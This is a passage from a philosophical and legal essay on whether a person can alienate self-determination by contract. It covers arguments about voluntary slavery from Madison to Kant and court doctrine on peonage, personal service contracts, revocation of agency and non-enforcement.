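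James Madison, later the fourth American president, gave two reasons for calling religious freedom inalienable when he opposed a Virginia bill to pay Christian teachers out of taxes in 1785. The first, which was close to Hutcheson's, was that people's opinions depend on the evidence as it appears to their own minds, so no one can form an opinion on another person's orders. The second was that "what is here a right towards men, is a duty towards the Creator". If Ruth owes God the worship that her conscience requires, a contract with Martin can't release her from that duty, just as an agreement with her neighbour can't cancel her debt to her bank.

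Neither reason depends on thinking that a religion is better for having been freely chosen. *If Religious Liberty Does Not Mean Exemptions What Might It Mean* (2025) likewise distinguishes the American Founders' idea of natural rights from modern appeals to moral autonomy. Madison's appeal to a duty to God does not depend on how belief works, so it can extend to duties to other people. Ruth has a duty to give her patients the right drugs, and she can't sign that away either. But the argument applies only to choices that the duty covers. If God does not mind whether Ruth lives in Aberdeen, her duty to God does not stop her from letting Martin decide.

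The argument from evidence, by contrast, covers every belief, including Ruth's beliefs about her own life, and if it succeeds, it shows that they can't be transferred. But the right of self-determination mostly concerns actions. Ruth can obey an order to move to Aberdeen even though she can't believe on command that she would be happier there. Hutcheson himself thought that people could alienate their labour.

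Defenders of religious freedom could close this gap for worship. An eighteenth-century tract attributed to the American minister Elisha Williams argued that an action is religious only if the person doing it understands and chooses it. If Ruth prays only because Martin orders her to, she is not really worshipping. This argument does not extend to ordinary work, because Ruth can work a hospital shift even if she does it only on Martin's orders.

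Hutcheson's other condition, that some human good may require the transfer, might still rule out lifelong surrender, because people can get nearly everything they would want from a master by delegating instead. The argument then depends on people's interests again. But the father in Block's example would say that his child's life is a good that requires the transfer.

### An agreement to obey every order

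McConnell extends Madison's argument from religion to morality in general. One can set out his version in five steps.

1. Someone who agrees always to obey another person agrees to do whatever he orders.
2. He may order her to do something morally wrong.
3. Her agreement cannot make a wrong act right.
4. So she should not make the agreement.
5. If she does make it, it does not bind her.

Suppose Ruth has signed a contract to obey Martin, and he tells her to falsify a patient's record. That would have been wrong before she signed, and the patient has not agreed to any change. Ruth still owes the patient an accurate record, so she can't also have a duty to Martin to falsify it.

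The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth alone. Ruth should not agree to pay twice what a car is worth, but if she does, she owes the money. McConnell's case is different because if Ruth agrees to always obey, she promises acts that she has no right to promise. This explains why she need not carry out Martin's wrongful orders, but not why she may ignore his other orders. If a builder agrees to put up a wall and bribe an inspector, he must not pay the bribe, but he may still owe his customer the wall.

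Critics can also object that promises bind people only provisionally. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may break that promise in order to take an injured stranger to hospital, and nobody concludes that the promise was void from the start. Ruth's promise to Martin might likewise bind her except when keeping it would be wrong.

This objection saves the agreement by making it less than total. To keep such a promise, Ruth has to judge whether each of Martin's orders is wrong and refuse those that are. She therefore keeps her moral judgement and the right to act on it, but perhaps little else, since she must still obey every other order.

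Arthur Kuflik defends the right to make such judgements in *The Inalienability of Autonomy* (1984). In a passage that Block quotes, Kuflik points out that if a slavery contract is valid, the person who has given up her autonomy "has no right to object, let alone to refuse" when her master tells her to violate an innocent person's rights. The right to object is worth having even for someone who usually defers. If Ruth thinks a doctor has prescribed too high a dose, she can ask him to check it, and she may reasonably follow his instructions once he has explained them. Without the right to question him, she could not tell a mistake from a good reason she had overlooked.

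The legal theorist Randy Barnett cited Kuflik in *Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights* (1986, online 2009). Barnett imagined that A agrees always to obey B, and B then orders A to violate C's rights. If the agreement is valid, A wrongs B by refusing and wrongs C by obeying. Barnett thought people's rights could not conflict in this way. Since a contract between A and B can hardly take away C's rights, he concluded that the contract could not bind A.

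Block replies that a contract may bind A to obey only orders that violate nobody's rights. He quotes Locke's principle that nobody can transfer more power than he has. A never had a right to attack C, so B could not buy one from him. Block also points out that a convict should refuse a prison warden's order to attack someone, but that this doesn't show the convict should be free to leave the prison.

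Block therefore concedes that nobody can hand over complete control of her future actions. But his limit rules out fewer orders than McConnell's, because some wrongs violate no right that a libertarian would enforce. If Martin forbids Ruth from visiting her dying mother, Block's contract requires her to stay away, whereas McConnell could say that obeying would be wrong despite her promise. Someone must also decide which orders the contract covers. Ruth has no protection against Martin's mistakes if he decides, but she has not given up her judgement if she decides herself.

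### A master who never orders anything wrong

McConnell's argument depends on the possibility of wrongful orders, so it is hard to apply to a perfectly good master. Suppose Ruth agrees to obey Martin, who has never asked anyone to do anything wrong. The obvious reply is that Ruth cannot know he never will, so the agreement is reckless even if he turns out to behave well.

This reply does not apply if the master cannot do wrong. Philosophers of religion discuss this case with God as the master. James Rachels argued that worshipping God would require unconditional obedience, which a morally autonomous person cannot give. One answer is that a person may have good reasons of her own to think that God's commands are always right. If so, she follows her own judgement when she obeys them.

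Ruth could say the same about a perfect Martin, but then she would hardly need the contract. She would obey because she thought his orders were right, just as she might follow a very good doctor's advice. The contract would matter only when an order seemed wrong to her. If Martin is infallible, she would then be mistaken, and obeying would be right. McConnell's five steps therefore don't show that it is wrong to promise obedience to an infallible master. They do apply to any human brother, since nobody has evidence that a human being is infallible.

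Choices that affect only Ruth are a bigger difficulty for McConnell, because they arise with ordinary masters. Suppose she lets Martin choose her flat, her meals and her hobbies, and the contract excludes any order that would make her wrong somebody. Martin then has almost no opportunity to order anything immoral. A defender of McConnell may answer that few choices are so private, since where Ruth works affects her patients, and how she spends her money may affect people who depend on her. But the same exclusion would protect these people. McConnell's argument rules out unlimited obedience, but not a two-year agreement to take whichever decent nursing job Martin picks.

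The argument would cover more cases if people had duties to themselves. Martin might then order Ruth to do something that wronged only herself, such as taking a job that would make her miserable. Barnett suggested that people may have a duty to live a good life. On his view, if someone agreed to give away her heart, this duty would entitle her to change her mind before the operation.

Block answers that libertarians recognise no duties to oneself, and that even if such duties exist, the father who sells himself to save his child does not breach one. Another problem is that someone who is owed a duty can usually release the person who owes it. If Ruth owes herself a good life, it is unclear why she can't release herself from that duty.

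Barnett denied that his proposal was paternalistic, on the grounds that it treats everyone alike. Block objects that banning everyone from eating crisps for the sake of their health would also treat everyone alike, and would plainly be paternalistic. He is right that applying a rule to everyone does not settle whether it is paternalistic.

### Parents and schools

McConnell's example of parents shows how much people can hand over without alienating anything. Parents are responsible for their child's education, but they may let others provide it. They must still monitor the child's progress and may make changes if things go badly. In the terms used for Ruth and Martin, they have delegated the child's education.

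Parents do not have to sit in on every lesson or understand the physics homework. But suppose they promised a school that they would never remove their daughter, whatever happened to her there. If a teacher then beat her, they would have to take her away, and the school could not complain that they had broken their promise. No agreement with the school can release them from their duty to protect her.

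Ellerman describes how medieval lawyers debated a similar distinction. They read in Roman law that the people had given their power to the emperor, but disagreed about whether the people had transferred that power irrevocably or only granted its use. Marsilius of Padua held that citizens could entrust lawmaking to someone for a time while remaining the real legislators. Both sides thought the people had consented, so they could not settle the dispute by asking whether the emperor ruled by consent.

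McConnell's example of the parents applies directly when Ruth's decisions affect people she is responsible for. If she lets Martin manage money she holds for an orphaned niece, she should check the accounts and be able to replace him. The example applies less clearly to her own savings. Parents have a duty to monitor the school because their child could suffer, whereas Ruth may decide that checking on her own money is not worth the trouble. She might still be wise to keep the power to dismiss Martin in order to protect her own interests, but the example does not show that giving it up would be wrong or impossible.

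### Rothbard and Barnett on the will

In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, republished by Mises Daily as *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts*, Murray Rothbard argues that people can sell shoes and houses because a buyer can take control of these things. He says nobody can hand over her will, or her control of her own mind and body, in the same way. He infers that she can't give up her right to that control either, and his argument applies whatever a master orders.

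He combines this with a theory of contract under which courts should enforce an agreement only if breaking it amounts to theft. Suppose Smith promises to obey the Jones Corporation for life in return for a million dollars, and later leaves. The company paid him on condition that he served, so he must return the million with interest. But he owes nothing for the future service the company expected, and nobody may force him to go back.

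Rothbard accepts that Smith may have a moral duty to keep his promise, so he concludes only that the contract is unenforceable. His conclusion applies whether or not Smith's choices affect anyone else. It also applies to short agreements, so an actor who has promised to appear at a theatre for one night may stay at home if he returns any advance.

However, Rothbard would let the theatre protect itself with a performance bond, under which the actor agrees beforehand to pay a fixed sum if he stays away. In Rothbard's example, the theatre would lose $10,000 and the bond is for $20,000, but he says the parties may agree on any amount. Ruth could therefore promise Martin her house and all her savings if she left him. A court that followed Rothbard would never order her to obey Martin, but it would give him the house and savings if she left.

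Barnett is more explicit about the step from the will to the right. He thinks a person cannot transfer a right to control something if she cannot transfer the control itself. After Ruth signs the contract, she can still resist Martin. Barnett concludes that she still has a right to resist, and that Martin therefore has no right to force her.

Block replies that abilities and rights differ. A sleeping person cannot resist an attacker, yet she has the same rights as when she is awake, so her rights do not depend on her ability to resist. Likewise, the thief who can carry off Ruth's computer gains no right to it.

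A right to control something can pass to a new owner even when the thing has a will of its own. Someone who buys a horse gains the right to ride it, although the horse may throw him off. Block thinks Martin could similarly acquire a right to use force on Ruth's body while her will remained hers. The horse, unlike Ruth, never consented, but that difference does not help Barnett, because he argues that even consent cannot transfer the right.

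Rothbard also called voluntary slavery a contradiction. He argued that a labourer who willingly serves a master is not yet a slave, and that if the master has to use violence to keep him, the slavery is no longer voluntary. Block replies with the example of a man whose kidnappers make him shovel coal until his spirit breaks and he does it without complaint. The man is still their captive, so willing service does not prove that a person is free. The example shows that Rothbard's account of slavery is too simple, but it does not support the claim that a contract can make violence acceptable, because the kidnapped man never signed one.

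Block also notes that Rothbard calls it fortunate that courts refuse to enforce slavery contracts. If such contracts were as impossible as square circles, no court could enforce one and there would be nothing to be thankful for. Rothbard could reply that the will cannot be transferred, but that courts can still use force as though it had been. This reply is sensible, but it means that the impossibility alone does not protect Ruth, and that she also needs a reason why courts should not use force.

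Stephan Kinsella, a libertarian lawyer who opposes enforcing slavery contracts, thinks that the argument from the will proves too much. In a passage quoted by Block, he observes that a convicted criminal still has a will, yet the authorities may imprison him to make him compensate his victim. The criminal has wronged somebody while Ruth has only changed her mind, which is a good reason to treat them differently. But that reason depends on what they did, not on their wills, which both of them have kept.

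Some philosophers accept that convicts keep the same rights. The libertarian writer George H. Smith thinks that rights based on moral agency can be neither forfeited nor sold, and concludes that the death penalty is unjustified. Byas (2017), in *Rights, Alienation & Forfeiture*, argues that if someone has a right merely because she is a person, she cannot lose it by contract or by crime while she remains a person. Byas therefore offers an account of self-defence that does not depend on attackers forfeiting their rights.

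This position is consistent, but it must still allow for ordinary consent. A patient remains a person when she releases a surgeon from his duty not to cut her, so its defenders would have to explain why Ruth can't release Martin for life.

Libertarians still debate these questions. In *Richman on Inalienable Rights*, Kinsella (2026) returns to Sheldon Richman's 1989 article "The Absurdity of Alienable Rights".

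### Ellerman on responsibility

Ellerman gives the fullest version of the claim that judgement and responsibility cannot be transferred, and he concentrates on responsibility. Suppose Ruth lends Martin a shovel. He takes over both the decisions about how to use it and the responsibility for what he does with it. If she instead hires herself out to him, she still has to decide whether to do as he says, and if she does, she shares responsibility for the result. Everyone accepts this about hired criminals, however detailed their instructions.

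Ellerman concludes that a slave could never carry out the contract. It requires her to become a thing, but she can only obey, and obeying is something a person does. A court that enforced the contract would treat her obedience as if it were the transfer she had promised. American courts faced this problem before the Civil War when slaves broke the law. An Alabama court held that slaves were persons when they committed crimes but things under civil law. Ellerman calls a legal system that accepts such contracts a fraud, and thinks that consenting to the fiction would not make it true.

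Block tries to show that people can sell moral responsibility. A mob boss might agree to bear any punishment that his hit man incurs, and a court could hold him to it. But Block acknowledges in a note that he is really discussing legal responsibility, and in another that the hit man must bear the penalty himself if the boss runs away. The boss has promised to cover the penalty for the killing, as an insurer might, but the hit man still did the killing.

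Ellerman is therefore right that Martin could not take away Ruth's moral responsibility, but it is less clear that a slavery contract requires him to. The contract could require only that Ruth obey, and allow Martin to punish her if she doesn't. Ruth could do everything it requires and remain fully responsible for her actions. In the decade before the Civil War, six American states passed laws under which free Black people could "voluntarily" become slaves. Those laws were monstrous, and one may doubt that anyone chose freely under them, but they gave masters legal power over people who never stopped being moral agents.

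If Ruth can't transfer her actions for life, she can't transfer them from nine to five either. Ellerman therefore embraces a conclusion most people would reject, that ordinary employment is invalid too, since it treats workers as rented tools when they are jointly responsible for what the business does. The *Source-Paper on Inalienability Theory* records that the Swedish politician Ernst Wigforss and the political theorist Carole Pateman also argued that nobody can separate labour from the person who performs it.

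A defender of employment can say that Ruth's hospital does not claim to own her actions. She has agreed to follow certain instructions for pay, and if she knowingly gives a patient the wrong drug, she is responsible along with whoever told her to. This seems a fair description of nursing. But if it answers Ellerman's objection to employment, a similar description would answer his objection to a promise to obey for longer and in more matters. The case against slavery would then need a different objection, such as that slavery leaves Ruth no way out.

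Ellerman's argument applies to all of Ruth's actions, including those that affect only her. If she moves to Aberdeen because Martin tells her to, she has still chosen to go. But her share of the responsibility matters less when her choice affects only her. A patient whose record she falsifies on Martin's orders can blame her as well as him, whereas if she dislikes Aberdeen, no victim is entitled to hold her to account, and she may be content to have followed his choice.

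### A contract that destroys one of its parties

Rousseau and Kant objected that total slavery would destroy the person who is supposed to keep the contract. In a passage of *The Social Contract* (1762) that Rothbard's chapter quotes, Rousseau wrote that anyone who renounces his liberty renounces his humanity, his rights and even his duties. Such a person's actions lose their moral value because he only does as he is told. Rousseau added that an agreement giving one side absolute authority and the other unlimited obedience is meaningless, because a master who can demand everything owes nothing, and the slave has no rights against him.

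The *Source-Paper on Inalienability Theory* quotes a 1793 essay in which Kant wrote that nobody can lose his standing as his own master through a contract, though he may lose it through a crime. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant called a contract to give up all one's freedom self-contradictory, because someone who did so would no longer be a person, and only a person can have a duty to keep a contract. Ruth would therefore either remain a person, and so not have given up all her freedom to Martin, or stop being one and owe him nothing.

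According to this argument, the contract is impossible even if Martin's orders harm no one, for example if he only ever tells Ruth what to eat. Hegel reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thought that people could give up only what was external to them, such as a house, and that a person's moral agency was not external to her.

Kant's dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because "person" can mean a being who is able to think and act morally or someone whom the law treats as having rights. Ruth will remain a person in the first sense whatever she signs, and that seems to be enough for her to have duties, even if a slavery contract takes away her rights. The Alabama court's ruling was unjust, but it described a system in which people with almost no civil rights still had legal duties. So someone can have duties but no rights without contradiction, though it may be very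 unjust to put them in that position.

Rousseau's complaint that the master owes nothing is stronger, because people make contracts to give each other claims. A slave with no claims has received no binding commitment in return for hers. But earlier defenders of voluntary servitude had not proposed such one-sided contracts. Ellerman quotes Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist, who held that a master must supply a lifelong servant with what he needs to live. Locke denied that people could give a master power over their lives, but he accepted that they could sell themselves into what he called "drudgery". Blackstone compared lifelong service to an apprenticeship that lasted longer than seven years.

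If Martin owes Ruth food and lodging, may not injure her, and may not order her to do wrong, she keeps some rights and all of her moral responsibility. The agreement then avoids the objections of Rousseau, Kant and McConnell. But Ruth has still promised to live where Martin says, do the work he chooses and never leave.

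## Why courts refuse to enforce total or lifelong personal commitments

A court can refuse to enforce Ruth's promise to obey Martin for life without deciding whether she had the moral power to make it, and even if the judges think she ought to keep it. They only have to decide what officials should do when she stops obeying. They could send her back by force, forbid her to work for anyone else, make her compensate Martin, or dismiss his claim. Courts have long faced this choice, because workers, actors and debtors have often promised their services and then changed their minds.

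### Peonage

Peonage is forced labour to pay off a debt. The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 abolished slavery and "involuntary servitude" in the United States, but employers could still argue that their workers had volunteered. Congress dealt with this in the Peonage Act of 1867, which voids any law or custom upholding "the voluntary or involuntary service or labor of any persons as peons". The same words remain in the U.S. Code (*Peonage abolished*, 2024). Soifer (2012) argues in *Federal Protection, Paternalism, and the Virtually Forgotten Prohibition of Voluntary Peonage* that Congress deliberately went further than the Amendment.

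Some people did choose peonage, at least in a sense. In the *Peonage Cases* (1903), a federal judge in Alabama recalled that many freed peons had returned to their masters, content to give up control over their persons if the masters fed and clothed their families. They may not have chosen freely, but the Peonage Act applies either way because it covers voluntary service too.

In *Samuel Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what the Act forbids. Clyatt travelled from Georgia to Florida, had two Black men, Will Gordon and Mose Ridley, arrested for larceny, and took them back to work off a debt. The Court held that voluntary and involuntary peonage differ only in how they begin. In both, the debtor must keep working until he has paid. But a man who contracts to work off a debt without entering peonage can stop at any time. His creditor may sue him for damages, but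 "no law or force compels performance".

Despite this distinction, the Court reversed Clyatt's conviction and ordered a new trial, because prosecutors had charged him with *returning* Gordon and Ridley to peonage and it found no evidence that the men had been peons before. Justice Harlan objected that the case disclosed "barbarities of the worst kind" and that the jury had been entitled to convict.

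Southern states also used criminal law to keep workers in their jobs. Hershaw, in *Peonage*, complained that these states had abandoned the old common-law principle that an employer's only remedy against a worker who quit was to sue. According to EBSCO's *Peonage and the Supreme Court*, the Court struck down Alabama laws that penalised workers for breaking their contracts in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). Alabama could also punish people again if they agreed to work for whoever paid their criminal fines and then left. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), the Court held that this was peonage too.

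Under these cases, American law does not accept Block's claim that earlier consent makes later force permissible. A debtor's agreement may justify a claim for money, but does not justify forcing him to work. The rule has exceptions. In *Clyatt* the Court set aside the special cases of sailors, apprentices and children, and left open whether a legislature could punish workers who abandon their posts in an emergency. Soldiers who desert can also be imprisoned.

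### Orders to work

Courts in England and the United States refuse to order people to perform personal services they have promised, even if they are well paid and not peons. Such an order is called specific performance, and courts do grant it for some other contracts, such as sales of land.

*The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts* (Krawiec and Oman, 2025) traces this refusal to English courts of the early nineteenth century, where judges worried mainly about supervising performance. A judge can easily tell whether a seller has handed over a house, but not whether a soprano is singing as well as she can. English judges began to speak of freedom and slavery in these cases only late in the century.

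American judges had already considered freedom in cases about servants. In 1821 the Supreme Court of Indiana released Mary Clark, a Black woman who had bound herself to work as a housemaid for twenty years. Her master relied on her agreement, but the judges said that her request for release showed she was no longer serving willingly, and that forcing her to continue would be involuntary servitude.

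The Thirteenth Amendment may not forbid every order to work. Oman (2009), in *Specific Performance and the Thirteenth Amendment*, argues that "involuntary servitude" had a narrower legal meaning when the states ratified the Amendment. The Supreme Court has never had to decide the question, because American courts do not make such orders.

Courts sometimes enforce a promise not to work elsewhere. In the English case of *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), the singer Johanna Wagner had promised to perform only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre and then accepted a better offer from a rival. The judge could not make her sing for Lumley, but he barred her from singing for the rival. Such an order leaves other occupations open, but if singing is the only way she can earn a living, it may put her under nearly as much pressure as an order to sing.

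Dagan and Heller (2023), in *Specific Performance*, report that courts in countries whose law descends from Roman law treat an order to perform as the normal remedy for any broken contract. Some of these countries still make an exception for personal work. Germany's code of civil procedure, for example, bars courts from using fines or imprisonment to make someone carry out a contract of service.

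### Limits on length and scope

Some legislatures also limit how long a contract of service can last. Section 2855 of California's Labor Code prevents an employer from enforcing such a contract against an employee more than seven years after she starts work. The actress Olivia de Havilland relied on an earlier version of this rule against Warner Bros. The studio had suspended her without pay when she refused parts, and claimed it could add the total suspension time, about twenty-five weeks, to the end of her contract.

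In 1944 a California appeal court ruled in favour of the actress Olivia de Havilland. It held that the state's seven-year limit on personal service contracts ran by the calendar, however much of that time she had spent working. It also held that she could not waive the limit in advance, because the legislature had enacted it for the public's benefit as well as hers. The court said that after seven years workers should be free to change employers or occupations if they think it wise.

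California later made an exception for recording artists. If a singer leaves after seven years without delivering all the albums she promised, the record company may sue her for damages, but she does not have to record the remaining albums.

A fixed limit of seven years is easy to apply, but it is too long for some commitments and does not cover others. It would allow Ruth to give up her choice of work for two years. Because it applies only to service, it also would not stop her from letting Martin choose her friends.

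Article 27 of the Swiss Civil Code is broader and vaguer. Nobody can give up any of their legal capacity, and nobody may surrender their freedom or restrict its use to a degree that violates law or morality. Swiss courts find a commitment excessive if it puts a person at another's mercy or restricts her economic freedom enough to endanger her livelihood. A judge applying this test to Ruth would look at how much Martin controls and for how long. Lifelong surrender would clearly fail. The two-year arrangement might pass, although the judge would want to know whether Martin could send her anywhere he liked.

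### Dismissing an agent

Agency law, which governs the powers a principal gives her agent, bears more directly on delegation. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Under these rules, the principal can normally revoke the agent's authority at any time, even if she has promised not to.

Suppose Ruth appoints Martin to manage her money for two years and promises in writing not to dismiss him. After six months she dismisses him. His authority ends when he learns of this. If she had no good reason, he can sue for the fees he has lost, but he can't go on investing her savings. Lawyers say she had the *power* to revoke his authority but not the *right*. Langdell took the same view of irrevocable offers.

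Revocation does not always protect her against outsiders. If Martin's bank has dealt with him for months and has not heard that she dismissed him, his next instruction may still bind her. She therefore needs to tell the bank as well.

The rule follows from the agent's role, which is to act on the principal's behalf and under her control. If Martin could ignore Ruth's instructions and refuse to be dismissed, he would have authority over her affairs without being answerable to her, and it would be hard to call him her agent. So a contract can make Ruth pay for dismissing him, but it cannot make her delegation of authority a permanent transfer.

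A principal cannot revoke a power she gave to secure the holder's own interest. Ruth might borrow £10,000 from Martin and give him a power to sell her car if she doesn't repay him. The security would be worthless if she could cancel the power when he tried to use it. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823), Chief Justice Marshall accepted that a borrower could not revoke the power he had given his lender to sell his shares in two ships, but held that the power ended when the borrower died.

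Someone who holds such a power is not really an agent, because he uses it for his own benefit. Ruth has also given up only limited control. Martin can sell the car but not decide where she lives, and his power ends when she repays the loan. He cannot obtain wider authority just by writing "irrevocable" on the document. If he lent her money in return for the power to choose her job until she repaid it, and someone then forced her to work, the arrangement would be peonage.

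The other important exception is the durable power of attorney, which continues after the principal loses the mental capacity to manage her affairs. At common law an agent's authority ended at that point. The rule had some logic, since the principal could no longer supervise the agent, but it left her without one just when she most needed help. Virginia allowed durable powers in 1954, and the other American states followed. England introduced a similar arrangement in 1985 and replaced it with the lasting power of attorney under the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

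If Ruth gives Martin a lasting power of attorney, she can revoke it as long as she has the mental capacity. If she then develops severe dementia, he will keep acting for her and she will be unable to dismiss him. Her illness, rather than her agreement, has taken away her ability to revoke the power, so she has not surrendered her right to decide, although it looks as if she has. Without the power, a court would usually appoint someone she did not choose.

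The Court of Protection can also end Martin's authority if he fails to act in Ruth's best interests, as the English Act requires. When Ruth signs the document, an independent person must certify that she understands it and that nobody has pressured her into it. Some decisions can never be Martin's, such as consenting to a marriage for her or casting her vote. The law therefore lets a person make an arrangement that she may later be unable to end, but it gives somebody else the power to end it for her.

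### The price of leaving

In these cases, courts rarely force a person to stay, though she may have to pay for leaving. This is close to the distinction Mill drew in his reply to Humboldt. The exceptions mostly concern public needs, such as defence, or powers over particular pieces of property. Even so, a right to leave by paying protects a person only if she can afford to pay.

Soifer points out that damages can be large enough to have nearly the same effect as an order to work. Courts in England and the United States limit this by refusing to enforce penalties, meaning agreed payments out of all proportion to what the other side stood to lose. So Ruth could not bind herself to Martin by promising him her house and savings if she left, though Rothbard would allow it. But the penalty rule would not protect her if Martin's real losses were huge.

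The Brazilian footballer Francelino Matuzalem left the Ukrainian club Shakhtar Donetsk before his contract had ended, and sports arbitrators ordered him and his new club to pay nearly €12 million. When they did not pay, Shakhtar obtained a ruling that would have banned him from football worldwide until they did. In 2012 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court set this ruling aside, though he still owed the debt. The court relied on the principle behind Article 27, since the ban would have given his former employer control over his career and made it harder for him to earn the money.

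Krawiec and Oman cite the danger of large damages awards as a reason for courts to order performance instead. They note that many people would find it less disruptive to do a job they dislike for a while than to face financial ruin. This seems right about a coach with six months left on his contract, but it does not justify an order, because he can choose to finish the contract if the damages would be worse.

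Dagan and Heller argue that paying damages interferes much less with a person's later life than having to perform the contract. Someone who owes money can decide how to earn it, while someone ordered to perform must do what she no longer wants to do. The difference is real for a nurse who owes £5,000 but much smaller for someone whose debt will take everything she can earn for thirty years, although bankruptcy may eventually release her.

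The legal power to leave is also of little use to someone who cannot leave for other reasons. Soifer discusses *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), which concerned two men with intellectual disabilities who had worked on a Michigan dairy farm for over a decade. They worked seven days a week, often for seventeen hours a day, at first for $15 a week and eventually for nothing. The Supreme Court set aside the convictions of the family that kept them. It held that a conviction for involuntary servitude required physical or legal coercion, or the threat of it, and that psychological pressure alone was not enough. Congress responded with a broader law in 2000. Courts and legislatures have been quicker to strike down contracts that forbid people to leave than to recognise that people can be unable to leave even when no contract binds them.

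### Whether non-enforcement removes a useful power

A promise that courts won't enforce is worth less to the person who receives it, and so to the person who makes it. Krawiec and Oman think the ban on court orders to work does real damage for this reason. An employer who cannot rely on a worker to stay will spend less on training her. Armed forces, which can imprison deserters, pay for their recruits' training and sometimes for advanced degrees. Private employers seldom do anything comparable, and many rely instead on clauses that stop a former worker from joining a competitor or make her repay training costs.

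The comparison with the armed forces is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the remedy. Governments have other reasons to train soldiers, including that soldiers can hardly pay for their own training in skills such as driving a tank.

They also give the example of Jennifer Lawrence, who was not yet a star when the film company Lionsgate cast her in *The Hunger Games*. Once the first film succeeded, Lionsgate needed her for the sequels. If she had refused, nobody could have calculated the lost profits with confidence, and an order barring her from other films would not have given Lionsgate a replacement.

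Krawiec and Oman would let courts order people to work if money is an inadequate remedy, both sides have expressly agreed to such orders, and they have roughly equal bargaining power. A sought-after coach might meet these conditions, but a schoolteacher usually would not. Telman (2025) finds the case for this limited change convincing.

### Calabresi and Melamed on inalienability

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect an entitlement, which can be used to compare the ban with the alternatives. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without the holder's agreement by paying a price that a court sets. Under an inalienability rule, the holder cannot sell it even to a willing buyer.

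Suppose Ruth has promised a hospital two years of work. After six months, another hospital offers her a job that is worth £30,000 more to her over the rest of the term. Her departure would cost the first hospital £10,000. If the first hospital can claim only damages, a liability rule protects its interest in her work. She pays £10,000, leaves, and is £20,000 better off. If the first hospital can get a court order that she stay, a property rule protects that interest, and the hospital can demand up to £30,000 to release her. She will probably leave under either rule, but the first hospital may get most of the gain under the property rule.

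Under the liability rule, the hospital is undercompensated if the court underestimates its loss. If it can prove only £4,000 of its £10,000 loss, it is left £6,000 short and may train fewer nurses next year. The property rule works badly if Ruth wants to leave because she is miserable, since she has no new employer offering her more money and may be unable to buy her release. Courts usually prefer to award damages, which protects her in this case at some cost to the hospital.

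Calabresi and Melamed thought an inalienability rule could be justified if a sale would harm third parties who could not practically pay to prevent it. They counted moral distress as a harm, such as a man's unhappiness at seeing slaves or people who have died after selling a kidney. They also allowed for paternalism, including rules people might want in advance to protect themselves from temptation.

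Their approach gives weight to commitment, since an inalienability rule is justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes. It therefore supports a ban on lifelong surrender much better than a refusal to hold a well-advised coach to a one-year contract. But it makes Ruth's protection depend on a calculation that could change. Counting distress is also risky, because people can be distressed by harmless things. If Martin's neighbours hated seeing a woman earn her own living, their unhappiness would count in favour of letting him stop her.

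### Kronman on fraud and regret

Anthony Kronman's *Paternalism and the Law of Contracts* (1983) defends several limits on contracts and gives different reasons for different limits. One reason, preventing fraud, applies to the rule in many American states that tenants cannot waive a landlord's duty to keep a rented home fit to live in. Hudson (1992), in *Immutable Contract Rules, the Bargaining Process, and Inalienable Rights*, explains Kronman's reasoning that if landlords obtain most waivers by trickery or pressure, and tenants can rarely prove it, enforcing all waivers may do more harm than enforcing none.

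Hudson objects that this justifies careful procedures rather than a ban. The parties could pay for them, which would spare the public the expense that worried Feinberg. For a slavery contract, Hudson imagines psychological tests, a lie detector, a six-month wait and a public hearing. He does not want courts to enforce even a contract that passes, but he thinks they would then need a different reason to refuse. His objection is a good one, because if fraud were the whole problem, Ruth could solve it by hiring enough experts.

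Kronman's other reason, which doesn't depend on fraud, is that people may come to regret their commitments. He distinguished regret, in which a person's values change and she no longer thinks her goal worth having, from disappointment, in which she fails to get what she hoped for. Someone who must keep serving a goal she has come to reject may find it hard to respect herself or to see her life as her own. Kronman thought this explained why the law limits people's power to contract away their personal liberty.

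This fits the preference for damages. If Ruth comes to believe that obeying Martin was a mistake, she can pay him what she owes and still live by her new values. No test of her consent at signing could remove this reason for refusing enforcement, because her values may change afterwards. However, regret is more serious in some cases than in others. Kronman's reasoning gives someone who has promised to obey for life a very strong claim to be released, but it gives little claim to a coach who leaves a short contract for a richer club, because he has probably not come to reject coaching.

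### Shiffrin on declining to help

Kronman and, in part, Calabresi and Melamed appeal to what is good for the person who signs. Seana Shiffrin's *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) defends non-enforcement without that appeal. The paper concerns unconscionable contracts, which courts refuse to enforce because their terms are grossly unfair. Shiffrin argued that a court may simply be unwilling to help one person exploit another, and need not be trying to protect the weaker party from her own bad judgement.

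Suppose Martin asks a friend to help him bring Ruth home after she has left. The friend refuses because he doesn't want to take part in treating her like that. He may have no opinion about whether she would be better off with Martin, and he has not overruled any of her decisions. Shiffrin thinks the community can refuse for the same kind of reason when Martin asks for help from its judges and police.

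One might reply that the state is not like a friend. Martin can find other friends, but the state forbids him to use force himself and also refuses to use it for him. For the father in Block's example, that refusal is enough to prevent his deal with the rich man. Even a right to damages would not reassure the rich man, who could hardly recover a million dollars from a father who had already spent it on a doctor.

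This shows that the state needs a good reason to refuse, since refusing can do someone great harm, but not that the reason must be paternalistic. The state may think that no official should hunt down an unwilling man for the rest of his life, even if the bargain was the best one open to him. It would then owe the father an explanation, and arguably some help with his child's treatment, but it would not owe him enforcement of the bargain.

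Shiffrin's argument is less successful with ordinary service contracts, because a club that has paid a coach generously and asks him to finish the season is not exploiting him. Krawiec and Oman also cite Shiffrin's later work to support the view that awarding money instead of the promised performance can undermine the morality of promising. A court that declines to order the coach back to work therefore needs another reason, such as the difficulty of supervising him or the value of letting people change course. Those reasons are weaker when his contract is short and his lawyer negotiated it, and Krawiec and Oman may be right that they do not justify refusing in every case.

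## Whether a person may bind their later self

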